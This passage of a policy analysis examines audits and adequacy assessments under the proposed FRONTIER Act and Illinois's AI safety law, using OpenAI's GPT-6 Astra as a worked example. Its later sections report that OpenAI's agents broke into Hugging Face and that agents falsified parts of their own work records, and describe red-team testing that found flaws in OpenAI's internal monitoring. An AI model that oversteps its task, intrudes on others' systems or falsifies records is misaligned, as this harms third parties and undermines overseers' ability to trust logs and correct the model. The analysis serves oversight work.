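They combine these choices into three packages. The table compares them with what the FRONTIER Act would require.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive | FRONTIER Act |
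|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist | Competent third party with experience of using frontier safety experts |
| Sources | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four groups | Whatever is reasonably necessary |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | A few controls | A detailed set of controls | Generally accepted auditing methods |
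| Public disclosure | That a review took place | Overall result | Summary report | Summary and redacted full report |
| Effect of noncompliance | No delay to development or release | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until more key areas comply | No automatic delay |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |

The bill would require more public disclosure than even the comprehensive package, but it matches the minimalist package on the effect of a bad finding. If an auditor reported that a company had ignored its main safety rule, the report alone wouldn't delay the company's next model.

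The yearly schedule also means that a developer could release a model the week after one audit ends and go almost a year before anyone outside checks whether it followed its own release rules. The Under Secretary could order an ad hoc assessment sooner for a very large developer but not for one in the middle tier. The paper considers reviews triggered by a planned release or a serious incident, which would bring in the reviewer when the risk is highest. Companies would resist these because a late review could delay a launch.

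Supporters of the bill tend to describe the compliance audit as easy. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation compares it to a professor glancing at an essay to see that the student answered the question. The comparison fits the minimalist package, but not a review that samples dozens of controls, interviews staff and reads system logs. The bill also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which suggests that its sponsors want a more thorough audit than King describes. If Congress and the companies budget for an easy audit, auditors will probably do only a cursory review.

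There is little direct evidence of how well such reviews work on AI developers. When the paper appeared, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission compliance reviews, but the paper reports no findings from a completed one. Its claim that reviews would improve compliance rests on research in other settings, such as evidence that employees perform better when they expect an audit. That evidence could also mean that staff behave well around a scheduled review and relax afterward, which the authors warn may happen.

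### GPT-6 Astra as a worked example

OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6 Astra model shows how far an auditor could get with a real framework. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, identifies Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At this level, a suitably equipped model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

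The decision took several weeks. In early August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary and said the company was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards across all stages of training.

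An auditor would first have to establish which rules applied, which would require every version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the date each took effect. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The table assumes that the April 2025 version still applied. That version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development" once a model reaches the Critical level, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. It also bars release of any model at the lower "High" level or above until OpenAI has sufficiently minimized the risks of release.

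| Requirement | Records to ask for | What the auditor could check | What depends on OpenAI's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether Astra has reached the Critical level | Test plans, dated results, internal messages about early warning signs | Which tests staff ran, when, and with what results | Whether the results amount to Critical capability |
| Have the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommend safeguards | Minutes, written recommendation, any dissent, the final decision | Whether the group made a recommendation and what management did with it | Whether the recommendation was sound |
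| Apply safeguards during development | Training logs, access lists, monitoring alerts, records of containment settings | Which safeguards ran, and from what date | Whether they "sufficiently" minimized the risk |
| Hold back release until the risks are low enough | Release approval, results of attempts to defeat the safeguards, estimates of remaining risk | Whether approval came before the release on 3 September | Whether the remaining risk was low enough |

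The dates could matter most, because the framework's duty begins when a model under development reaches the Critical level, not when OpenAI announces it. Suppose the auditor found from the logs that Astra could already break into well-protected systems in mid-July, while the stronger safeguards started in August. OpenAI could reply that nobody can apply a rule before knowing that it applies. The auditor would then have to find out when staff first had good reason to suspect the capability. The September announcement couldn't settle that, but old test results and messages might.

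Some of OpenAI's public claims would be easy to test. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a task submitted through OpenAI's programming interface will stop if the safeguards flag it. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the flagged action. An auditor could submit tasks that should set off the safeguards and check whether they respond as reported. Judging the design would be harder. If users could approve a flagged action themselves, the review step might restrain an AI agent that had exceeded its instructions, but it would do little against a hacker who had given the instructions. If the framework didn't address this gap, evaluating it would be the job of an adequacy assessor.

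The word "sufficiently" leaves the auditor two options. The auditor could check only that the right committee made the judgment by the right process, in which case OpenAI would pass as long as its leaders had met and agreed. Or the auditor could assess whether the judgment was reasonable given the evidence. Financial auditors often do this with management's estimates, such as how many borrowers won't repay their loans, and the bill's reference to generally accepted auditing methods gives an AI auditor some grounds for doing the same. But banks have decades of data on unpaid loans, and nobody has a comparable record of what happens after the release of a model like Astra.

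If OpenAI's framework had instead said that no model at the Critical level may have internet access during training, the auditor could determine from network logs in a few days whether OpenAI had complied. The rule would also have made clear what counted as a violation.

### The reward for writing vaguely

Penalizing companies for breaking promises but not for making weak ones gives them a reason to promise less or to use vaguer words. Suppose one developer promises to run a pathogen filter on every product that uses a dangerous model. If the filter fails for ten days, the developer could owe up to $10 million. A rival that promises only "safeguards appropriate to the risk" could leave its filter off all year and be in less legal danger, because it could argue that it had considered the matter and found other measures appropriate.

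Some companies have already written vague language into their frameworks. Homewood and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first framework called its own risk thresholds "speculative", and that Anthropic's policy said the company "may" seek outside expert advice before its final decisions. They warn that reviews of such vague commitments could become box-ticking exercises. The companies wrote this language without facing any legal penalty, so these examples don't show that audits cause vagueness. Some vagueness is honest, since a company may not yet know which safeguards will work on its next model. But if companies wrote this loosely when a broken promise brought only embarrassment, fines alone are unlikely to make them more precise.

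The bill's supporters could answer that federal minimum requirements would stop the worst of this. For example, the Under Secretary could require companies to do what Homewood and colleagues urge them to do voluntarily: replace optional clauses with commitments to take a specified action if a stated condition arises. This would make promises more precise but not stricter, because a company could still set its virology threshold at 95%, and the filter would almost never have to run.

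Section 4(c) directs the auditor to check whether a company complied with its own framework, but doesn't mention the federal regulations that set minimum requirements. An auditor could therefore find that a company had fully followed a framework that didn't meet those requirements. The Under Secretary's staff would have to read each framework themselves to enforce them.

Publication is another restraint, but it didn't stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from publicly loosening parts of their frameworks. Customers, journalists and rival companies could compare frameworks and criticize the vague ones, and a bank choosing between two AI suppliers might prefer the one with firmer promises. But vague wording is harder to criticize than a broken promise, since a reader can't point to anything the company did wrong.

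The paper suggests that reviewers point out every commitment too vague to test, which could make publication more effective. A sentence such as "we could not determine whether the company kept 14 of its 40 commitments" would give customers and reporters something definite to ask about. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require the audit report to identify vague commitments. The report must include recommendations only where the auditor finds a deviation, and a commitment too vague to break can't produce one. Congress could add vague commitments to the report's required contents, which would probably reduce the reward for vagueness more easily than any other change to the audit.

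The separate adequacy assessment is the strongest reply where it applies. An IVO would judge the framework by a standard that the company didn't write, and could report that the language was too loose to show enough mitigation. A very large developer would then have to explain itself to the Under Secretary. It would still have some reason to write vaguely, because that lowers the risk of fines for breaking its own rules, but it could no longer expect to pass easily.

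Middle-tier developers would have no IVO. King defends this as matching effort to risk, which is reasonable if smaller companies' models are less dangerous. But the tiers depend on money, and a company with $4 billion in revenue over three years could train a model as capable as Astra. Its framework would get the least outside scrutiny, even though it would have the most to gain from a vague one. The objection still largely applies to middle-tier developers unless the Under Secretary sets strict minimum requirements.

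### What the Illinois auditor must judge

Illinois has already passed a law requiring a compliance audit with a wider scope. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Starting on 1 January 2028, these developers must publish a framework and retain an auditor.

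Its audit clause uses much of the same wording as the federal bill, which followed later that month. The Illinois report must also state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe material deviations and assess internal controls. But the federal auditor would compare the company's conduct with its framework, while the Illinois auditor must compare it with "the requirements of this Section", meaning the whole of section 10. The Illinois auditor therefore has to judge whether the company:

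- has a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it applies mitigations after testing and how it manages risks from internal use
- implements the framework and complies with it
- reviews the framework yearly and publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days
- publishes the required information when it releases a new model
- sends the state regular summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use
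- redacts only what the law allows
- avoids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with the framework

Illinois's ban on misleading statements could lead an auditor to look well beyond the company's framework. When OpenAI released Astra, it wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had "significantly strengthened" its protections against harmful cyber actions. If a company made that claim after the Illinois audits begin, its auditor would have reason to ask what had changed and whether the new protections worked. The federal compliance auditor would have to ask only if the framework promised those protections. Illinois excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a reasonable, honest mistake about a safeguard's strength wouldn't violate the ban.

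Even with this wider scope, the audit doesn't assess whether a framework is adequate. The virus company's framework requires a filter on its chat app but doesn't cover the interface for software developers. An Illinois auditor could find that the framework covers all ten subjects and that the company follows it. The missing filter would be a violation only if the company had claimed, for instance, that all its products block help with biological weapons. Section 10 also doesn't require thresholds to be strict or promises to be precise, so companies still benefit from writing vaguely.

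*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the whole act, but the act's text limits it to section 10. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in section 15. An auditor who followed the text could check whether the company had used the incident procedures in its framework but wouldn't have to check whether it had met the state's deadline. Levi and colleagues also suggest a trial audit before the law requires one. This would help because, under both the Illinois act and the federal bill, the first official auditor may arrive on the day the first framework appears.

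A federal law could replace the Illinois audit even without preempting it. Under the version of SB 315 that the state Senate passed, a developer may comply by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit might fail that test because it does not cover misleading statements or the company's other duties under the law. For a very large developer, Illinois could reasonably accept the federal package anyway, since an IVO would examine the question that the state's auditor does not have to answer.

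## Judging whether a framework is good enough

In the adequacy assessment, an IVO would judge a very large developer's precautions by a standard that Congress wrote.

### What the IVO would assess

The U.S. House of Representatives bill has the IVO assess the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and "mitigation of detected risks". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the same four items from the June draft, so the sponsors kept them when they split the single review into two checks.

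The company in the virus example could fail on any of the four:

- Its framework is too narrow, because the rule on pathogen filters covers only the chat app.
- Its governance is weak if the head of sales can overrule the safety team the week before a launch.
- Its risk monitoring is poor if nobody would notice customers getting help with viruses through the interface for software developers.
- Its mitigation is inadequate if the filter misses requests that a user splits across several chats.

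The last item covers only risks that someone has detected. A company that never tested its model's virology skills would have no detected risk to mitigate, so the IVO would have to catch the omission under one of the other three items. Such omissions are common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They found that no company had committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk it didn't already track.

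If the IVO later learned something that overturned a favorable finding, it would have seven days to report the change.

### The acceptability test

Section 2(1) sets the IVO's standard by defining "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Rep. Trahan's office calls this definition the benchmark for the IVO's assessment.

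The simplest way to put the test into numbers is to compare expected values. Let B be the model's anticipated benefits in dollars, reduced to allow for the chance that they never arrive. For each catastrophe the model could contribute to, multiply its probability p by the loss L it would cause, then add up the results. The mitigation is acceptable if

B > p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Mitigations mostly reduce the right-hand side by making a catastrophe less likely or less severe. They can also reduce B a little. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens will sometimes block a vaccine researcher.

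The bill prescribes neither this formula nor a way to count benefits. An IVO could instead weigh benefits against risks by judgment, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs. But the FDA has clinical trials that measure both, and no one can run a trial to measure how often a chatbot leads to a pandemic.

Suppose a model has anticipated benefits of $50 billion. If we value each death at $13 million, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation has used in recent years, a catastrophe that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion. The benefits and probabilities in this table are invented.

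| Catastrophe | Probability | Expected loss | Result if B is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in damage | 1% | $10 million | Passes easily |
| One million deaths | 0.01% | $1.3 billion | Passes |
| One million deaths | About 0.38% | $50 billion | Breaks even |
| One million deaths | 1% | $130 billion | Fails |

The model in the first row would pass even if the $1 billion loss were certain. For a model this valuable, the smallest events the bill defines as catastrophes would hardly affect the result.

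If an AI-assisted pandemic would kill a million people, whether the model passes depends on the estimated probability of that pandemic. One competent assessor might estimate 0.01% and pass the model, while another might estimate 1% and fail it. There is no record of past AI-assisted pandemics to show whose estimate is closer.

If the IVO averaged the two estimates, the result would still depend on how much weight it gave each one. With equal weights, the probability would be 0.505% and the expected loss about $66 billion, so the model would fail. If the higher estimate got less than about 38% of the weight, the model would pass.

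The word "ensure" in the definition might help, though the text fits two readings. An IVO could argue that a mitigation ensures benefits outweigh risk only if the model passes on every credible estimate, and this model would fail. A developer would reply that nobody can be sure about a rare event, and that Congress can't have meant to ban every model that one expert is pessimistic about.

The formula also allows more risk from more valuable models. With benefits of $500 billion, a model could pass with almost a 3.8% chance of killing a million people. Many people would find that unacceptable however useful the model was. An IVO could try to avoid this result by giving mass deaths extra weight. That would be defensible, because economists derive the value of preventing a death from what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and losing a million people at once could also bring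 down hospitals, businesses and governments.

### Counting the benefits

The benefits could be as hard to estimate as the probability of disaster. The company's revenue is the easiest number to find, but it leaves out what the model is worth to users beyond what they pay, and benefits to everyone else, such as a new drug that a laboratory finds with the model's help. The company would have the best information about these benefits and a strong reason to be optimistic. An IVO would need economists as well as computer scientists to assess them.

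The IVO would also have to choose what to compare the model with. Users might value it at $50 billion compared with having no such AI. But if a rival sells a model nearly as good, withholding this one might cost users only $2 billion, and the break-even probability would drop from 0.38% to about 0.015%. The bill settles part of the equivalent question for risk. Its exclusion for publicly available information doesn't apply when the only other source is another foundation model, so a developer couldn't excuse its model's virus instructions by pointing out that a rival's chatbot also gives them. For consistency, an IVO might ignore rivals when it counts benefits too, which would mean using the $50 billion figure.

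Risks and benefits also have to be compared over the same period. Suppose the $50 billion in benefits is spread evenly over ten years, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people is 0.1%. The expected loss is $13 billion a year, against benefits of $5 billion a year, so the model fails. But if the IVO compared one year of risk with ten years of benefits, it would weigh $13 billion against $50 billion, and the model would pass. The right period could be very long for a model whose weights the company publishes, because people could go on misusing it years after better models had made it of little use to everyone else.

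The test also leaves unclear whether to count smaller harms, because it weighs benefits only against catastrophic risk. If criminals used the model for $20 billion of small frauds, one IVO could subtract those losses from the benefits, which would reduce the net benefit to $30 billion and the break-even probability to about 0.23%. Another IVO could leave the frauds out because they are not catastrophic.

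### Cheap safeguards and people who gain nothing

The test compares totals, so it doesn't require a company to reduce the risk further once its model passes. For the model with a 0.01% chance of causing a million deaths, if a second filter would halve that chance for $20 million, it would reduce the expected loss by $650 million, more than 30 times its cost. Most people would expect a careful company to buy the filter, but the test doesn't require it because the model already passes.

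The IVO would probably not have to recommend the filter either. The corrective actions in its report are those "necessary to achieve" the acceptable level, which this model has already reached. The IVO could still suggest the filter informally, and the company might well agree. But an IVO that failed the model for lacking the filter would apply a stricter test than the one in the bill.

The test also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. The benefits of a frontier model go mainly to its customers and the company's shareholders, while a pandemic caused with its help could kill people who have never used it. A drug's risks usually fall on the patient it might cure, who can refuse to take it.

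Economists sometimes defend this kind of comparison by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In the example, though, no company could pay $13 trillion, and many of the people owed compensation would be dead. Comparing totals is easier to defend when the same people receive the benefits and bear the risk, such as when a model helps hospitals find new treatments but also makes their computers easier to attack.

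The test does have an advantage over a rule based only on harm, because an IVO could count the ways a model reduces catastrophic risks as well as the ways it creates them. A model that finds flaws in software can help a utility repair its systems before anyone attacks them, and a model with knowledge of virology can speed up work on vaccines. An IVO could therefore pass a model that a simple ban on dangerous capabilities would block.

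### Other yardsticks

Congress could instead have set a fixed limit on risk, such as no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a million deaths. The auditor would then compare the estimated risk with the limit and wouldn't have to count benefits.

Stelling and colleagues want companies to set such limits themselves, as a stated probability and severity of harm. Without a stated limit, a company implicitly decides how much risk is acceptable when it chooses its mitigations, and outsiders can't easily examine that decision. A written limit would also make it obvious if a company weakened its standard. But all 12 companies scored below 25% for defining the risk they would tolerate, and often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", so an IVO couldn't simply adopt a limit from the developer's own framework.

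A fixed limit may make uncertainty about probability matter less, but it doesn't remove it. If the limit is 0.001%, a model fails whether its real risk is 0.01% or 1%, so the two assessors from the earlier example would agree. If the limit is 0.1%, they would disagree again. A strict limit could also block a model with enormous benefits.

To make a limit usable, Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measure of how dangerous the model is, such as its virology score, with a measure of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of pathogen requests that a filter blocks. If the score passes 60%, for example, the filter must block 99% of those requests. The company then has to explain why meeting both targets keeps the risk below the limit. That explanation requires a model of how the harm would happen, but only Meta and xAI described concrete scenarios or causal pathways, and none of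 the 12 companies published probability or severity scores for its risks. The acceptability test depends on the same scores, so an IVO would have to produce them itself or get them from the company privately.

A second option is to adopt the standard in British safety law and require companies to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A company would clearly have to add the $20 million filter. It might even have to spend $1 billion to reduce the expected loss by $650 million, since that cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the gain.

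Uncertainty about the risk matters less under this standard when a safeguard is cheap. If the filter halves the risk, it is worth $650 million when the original probability is 0.01% and $65 billion when it is 1%. The two assessors would disagree about how dangerous the model is but agree that the company should buy the filter. They would still need evidence that the filter halves the risk, which is hard to get.

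Under this approach, a company could do everything practicable and still have a very dangerous model. British regulators therefore combine it with an upper limit on risk, above which they won't normally allow the activity.

The third option is a safety case, in which the company would have to argue that its model is safe enough and support each step with evidence. Regulators require safety cases from operators of offshore oil platforms, among others. Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that its safeguards prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

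The virus company couldn't use the first argument after its model scored 71%. It would have to argue that its safeguards work everywhere customers can reach the model. The missing filter on the developers' interface would contradict that argument, so the auditor could reject the safety case without estimating the chance of a pandemic. But a safety case doesn't define "safe enough", so the auditor still needs a limit or some other standard.

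| Yardstick | What the auditor has to decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability test | Whether total benefits exceed expected catastrophic losses | Both totals are very uncertain, and cheap safeguards can be left out |
| Fixed risk limit | Whether the remaining risk is below the limit | Someone has to choose the limit, and it ignores benefits |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Which further safeguards exist, how much they cost and how much they help | May allow a very high risk if nothing practical would reduce it |
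| Safety case | Whether the company's argument holds and the evidence supports each step | Needs a separate standard for "safe enough" |

The last three work well together. A law could set an upper limit, require every practicable safeguard below it, and make the company present its argument as a safety case. An IVO could also ask for a safety case under the FRONTIER Act, since the bill doesn't prescribe the IVO's methods, but it would have to base its final verdict on the acceptability test.

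### How outside graders have scored frameworks

Researchers have already tried to judge frameworks without a legal standard. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F. The criterion closest to an IVO's job is credibility, or how likely a framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. A grader would look for a clear explanation of how the framework's rules reduce risk, supporting evidence, and agreement among experts. A separate criterion, robustness, covers safety margins, backup measures, stress tests and regular revision. The other five concern whether the company can and will follow its framework, and whether outsiders can check.

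The sample grades in the paper are for hypothetical frameworks, so they aren't evidence about real companies. The paper warns that graders could reach different scores because ideas such as robustness are hard to measure. It also advises against a single overall grade, because an A for everything else could hide an F for credibility and robustness. An IVO would have less freedom to avoid an overall judgment, because it has to conclude whether mitigation is acceptable.

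Alaga and colleagues also left "acceptable" undefined, noting that each developer set its own level because there was no universal standard. They thought governments should ultimately decide what level is acceptable, so that companies don't "grade their own homework". The FRONTIER Act would replace the developers' private definitions with a public one, which is an improvement even though the public definition is vague.

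The SaferAI study is much more detailed. Stelling and colleagues scored every framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, which is a large improvement but still far short of 100%.

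The gap was largest in governance, where the combined framework scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. An IVO could use this finding, because a company would struggle to argue that a risk officer or an internal audit team is impractical when a competitor already has one. The combined framework scored only 39% in risk analysis, which includes setting limits and thresholds. An IVO would therefore find fewer good examples to recommend in the area that matters most to the acceptability test.

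A high score doesn't mean that a framework is adequate, though. The study checked whether a framework described a process, not how well the process would work. If the virus company raised its threshold to 95% and explained the new rule clearly, it could score well for having a threshold and still release almost any model without a filter. A low score is more informative, but the graders looked only at the frameworks, and a company may do more in private than it promises in public. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company that came third.

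The newest grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on six subjects, including safety frameworks. Each expert chose how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute published the average of their grades. Five of the companies also appear in the SaferAI study.

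| Company | Stelling and colleagues: overall score | Future of Life Institute: safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two sets of graders rank the companies in almost the same order, differing only on Google and Meta, which SaferAI separated by one percentage point. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because there are only five companies and the institute's four framework indicators have the same names as SaferAI's four categories. The graders also read different documents. SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025, while the institute collected evidence until June 2026, after Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause.

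SaferAI and the institute agree much less about how good the frameworks are. SaferAI's 34% would be a failing grade in most American courses, while the institute's B- would be a respectable pass. SaferAI compared the frameworks with practice in industries where safety is mature, while the institute's reviewers used absolute standards that each could interpret. Companies can be ranked without agreement on how good is good enough, but an IVO needs that agreement because it has to decide whether one company's mitigation is acceptable. A ranking can't settle that, since even the best company could fall short and even the worst could be acceptable.

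Readers also can't check how closely the institute's seven reviewers agreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. An average of C could come from seven Cs or from a mixture of As and Fs. The SaferAI graders reviewed one another's scores and revised them until few disagreements remained, so their results don't show how far independent graders would have differed. They did publish their reasons for every score, so a reader can challenge a particular one.

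Graders can also disagree because they count different things. A third project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they graded only the frameworks, while other assessments also considered safety research and the reports that companies publish with their models. Even the institute's framework grades reflect more than the documents. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- and DeepSeek got an F, though none of the three has published a framework. The institute attributes all three grades largely to Chinese regulation.

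Outside grading is more useful for finding specific gaps than for deciding who passes. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. An IVO could investigate both points in the governance part of its review. It would also see what the graders couldn't, including internal test results and messages staff sent before a release.

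### Can practice fill in the standard?

Supporters of a broad test have a reasonable case for settling the details later. Congress can't predict which tests will be useful in three years, and American law often starts with a vague standard that becomes more precise through use. For example, drivers have a duty of reasonable care, and courts have spent more than a century working out what that means.

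Fathom, which praised the bill for leaving testing methods open, also welcomes the government's power to revoke the license of a verifier whose work proves inadequate in practice. Fathom helped develop the IVO model and promotes it around the country, so it has an interest in the bill's success.

The bill provides two ways to specify the details of the test. Each IVO must propose its benchmarks, metrics and methods when it applies for a license, and the Under Secretary must approve them. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for all assessments within 180 days of enactment. These requirements could settle many of the questions about how to count by setting a common value for a death and a common period for risks and benefits, specifying whether IVOs should subtract ordinary harms, and requiring a range of probabilities instead of a single guess. Two IVOs with the same evidence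 would then be less likely to reach opposite verdicts.

Learning from experience will be harder than it is with drivers. Courts see thousands of car accidents a year and publish their decisions. AI catastrophes should be very rare, and companies could redact much of the reasoning in the public versions of IVO reports. If an IVO wrongly passes a model with a 1% chance of killing a million people, there is a 99% chance that no such disaster happens and the IVO appears to have been right. Fathom's idea of holding verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes would work better with smaller and more frequent events, such as stolen model weights or customers getting past a filter.

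Regulations also can't change the test. An Under Secretary who told IVOs to fail every model above a fixed risk limit, whatever its benefits, would contradict section 2(1), and a developer could challenge the rule in court. The Under Secretary might still be able to require cheap safeguards through the separate power to set minimum requirements for frameworks. If courts accept that those requirements can be substantive, the Under Secretary could require every framework to include a promise to adopt all reasonably practicable mitigations. The developer would then have to adopt the $20 million filter even if its model passes the acceptability test.

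A smaller change would leave the test as it is but make clearer how much risk it allows. The Under Secretary could require each IVO to report the break-even probability for the worst catastrophes it considered and explain why it believes the real probability is lower. For the invented model with $50 billion in benefits, the IVO would have to report that the model could pass with almost a 1-in-260 chance of a million deaths. Officials could then ask what evidence rules out a higher probability.

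## What outside assessors can learn about whether mitigations work

Any estimate of a model's risk depends partly on how well its mitigations work, and outside assessors can learn some things about mitigations much more reliably than others. They can fairly easily find out whether a pathogen filter was on last month. Finding out whether the filter would stop a determined attacker is harder, and predicting how an AI agent will behave when it thinks nobody is checking is hardest.

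### Records and interviews

Records are the strongest evidence because they concern things that have already happened. If the virus company's logs show that its filter ran all year, and its access lists show who could have turned it off, the assessor needs little guesswork on either point. But the logs don't show whether the filter blocks the right requests.

At AI developers, unlike at most audited companies, the systems under review can sometimes alter the records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, outside investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports clear evidence in at least 96 of them that an agent had falsified part of the record. The false entries METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out having missed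 more convincing ones. Before relying on a log, an assessor should find out whether a model could have changed it.

Interviews help an assessor understand the records and learn which ones to ask for. METR's team spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to find out how staff had assembled the data. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. An engineer's belief that a safeguard works isn't proof, so the assessor still has to test the safeguard.

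### Trying to break the defenses

In a security test, specialists try to do what an attacker would, such as stealing a model's weights or getting past the company's internal monitoring. A successful break-in proves there is a weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that this team didn't find a way in with the time and tools it had. If the team gives up after two weeks, the assessor has learned little about whether a foreign intelligence service, which might keep trying for two years, would also fail.

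Security tests tend to give firmer evidence than tests of a model's behavior, because an assessor can check some parts of a computer system completely. For example, the company can list every account with permission to copy the model's weights. Behavioral tests can't cover every way of asking a question about viruses, because there are too many to list.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried this kind of work at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal monitoring system. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An IVO in the same position would have firm evidence of the flaws but would have to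 rely on the company's word that they were fixed. OpenAI was also expanding the system during the review, so the findings apply to the system as it stood on 21 July.

Tests of misuse safeguards work similarly, except that the testers pose as customers who want dangerous help. They send the model many requests and count how often it provides that help. The count looks more precise than a security team's opinion, but it can easily make a safeguard seem more reliable than anyone has shown it to be.

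### What a clean result proves

Suppose the virus company's testers make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous answers past the filter, and the filter blocks every one. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the filter fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

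(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is about p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 attempts without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
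| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | One in a million | 1 |

Someone who made 1,000 independent attempts against a filter with a 0.3% failure rate would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. This is one reason to close the accounts of people who keep trying. An assessor who tested the filter but not the account closures would miss much of the system's protection or weakness.

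The bound applies only to the kinds of attempt that the testers made. If they sent all 1,000 requests through the chat app, they learned nothing about the interface for software developers, where the virus company has no filter. The attempts also need to be independent. A program could easily produce three million requests by rewording 50 originals, but the results might be little more informative than 50 trials, and 50 trials with no successful attack give a bound of about 6%. Real attackers look for an approach that works and then use it repeatedly, rather than picking their attempts at random.

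Even a tight bound on how often the filter fails does not bound the chance of a catastrophe, because someone who gets an answer about a virus still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. To apply the bill's acceptability test, an IVO would have to estimate the chance of each remaining step, which it cannot do by testing the filter.

### What a model is able to do

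Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do when its safeguards are off or don't apply. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer system during a test, the assessor knows it has that ability. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the testers may have written bad instructions, allowed too little time or left out tools that a criminal would add.

The test may also have faults. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. METR notes that the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited that way. An agent that obeyed the rules and made no mistakes would therefore score only 60% to 70%. If a company set its risk threshold at 75% on this test, no agent that followed the rules could reach it.

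Other tests have become too easy. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had already estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If a framework called for stronger safeguards at 40 hours, that estimate couldn't show whether the model had reached the threshold.

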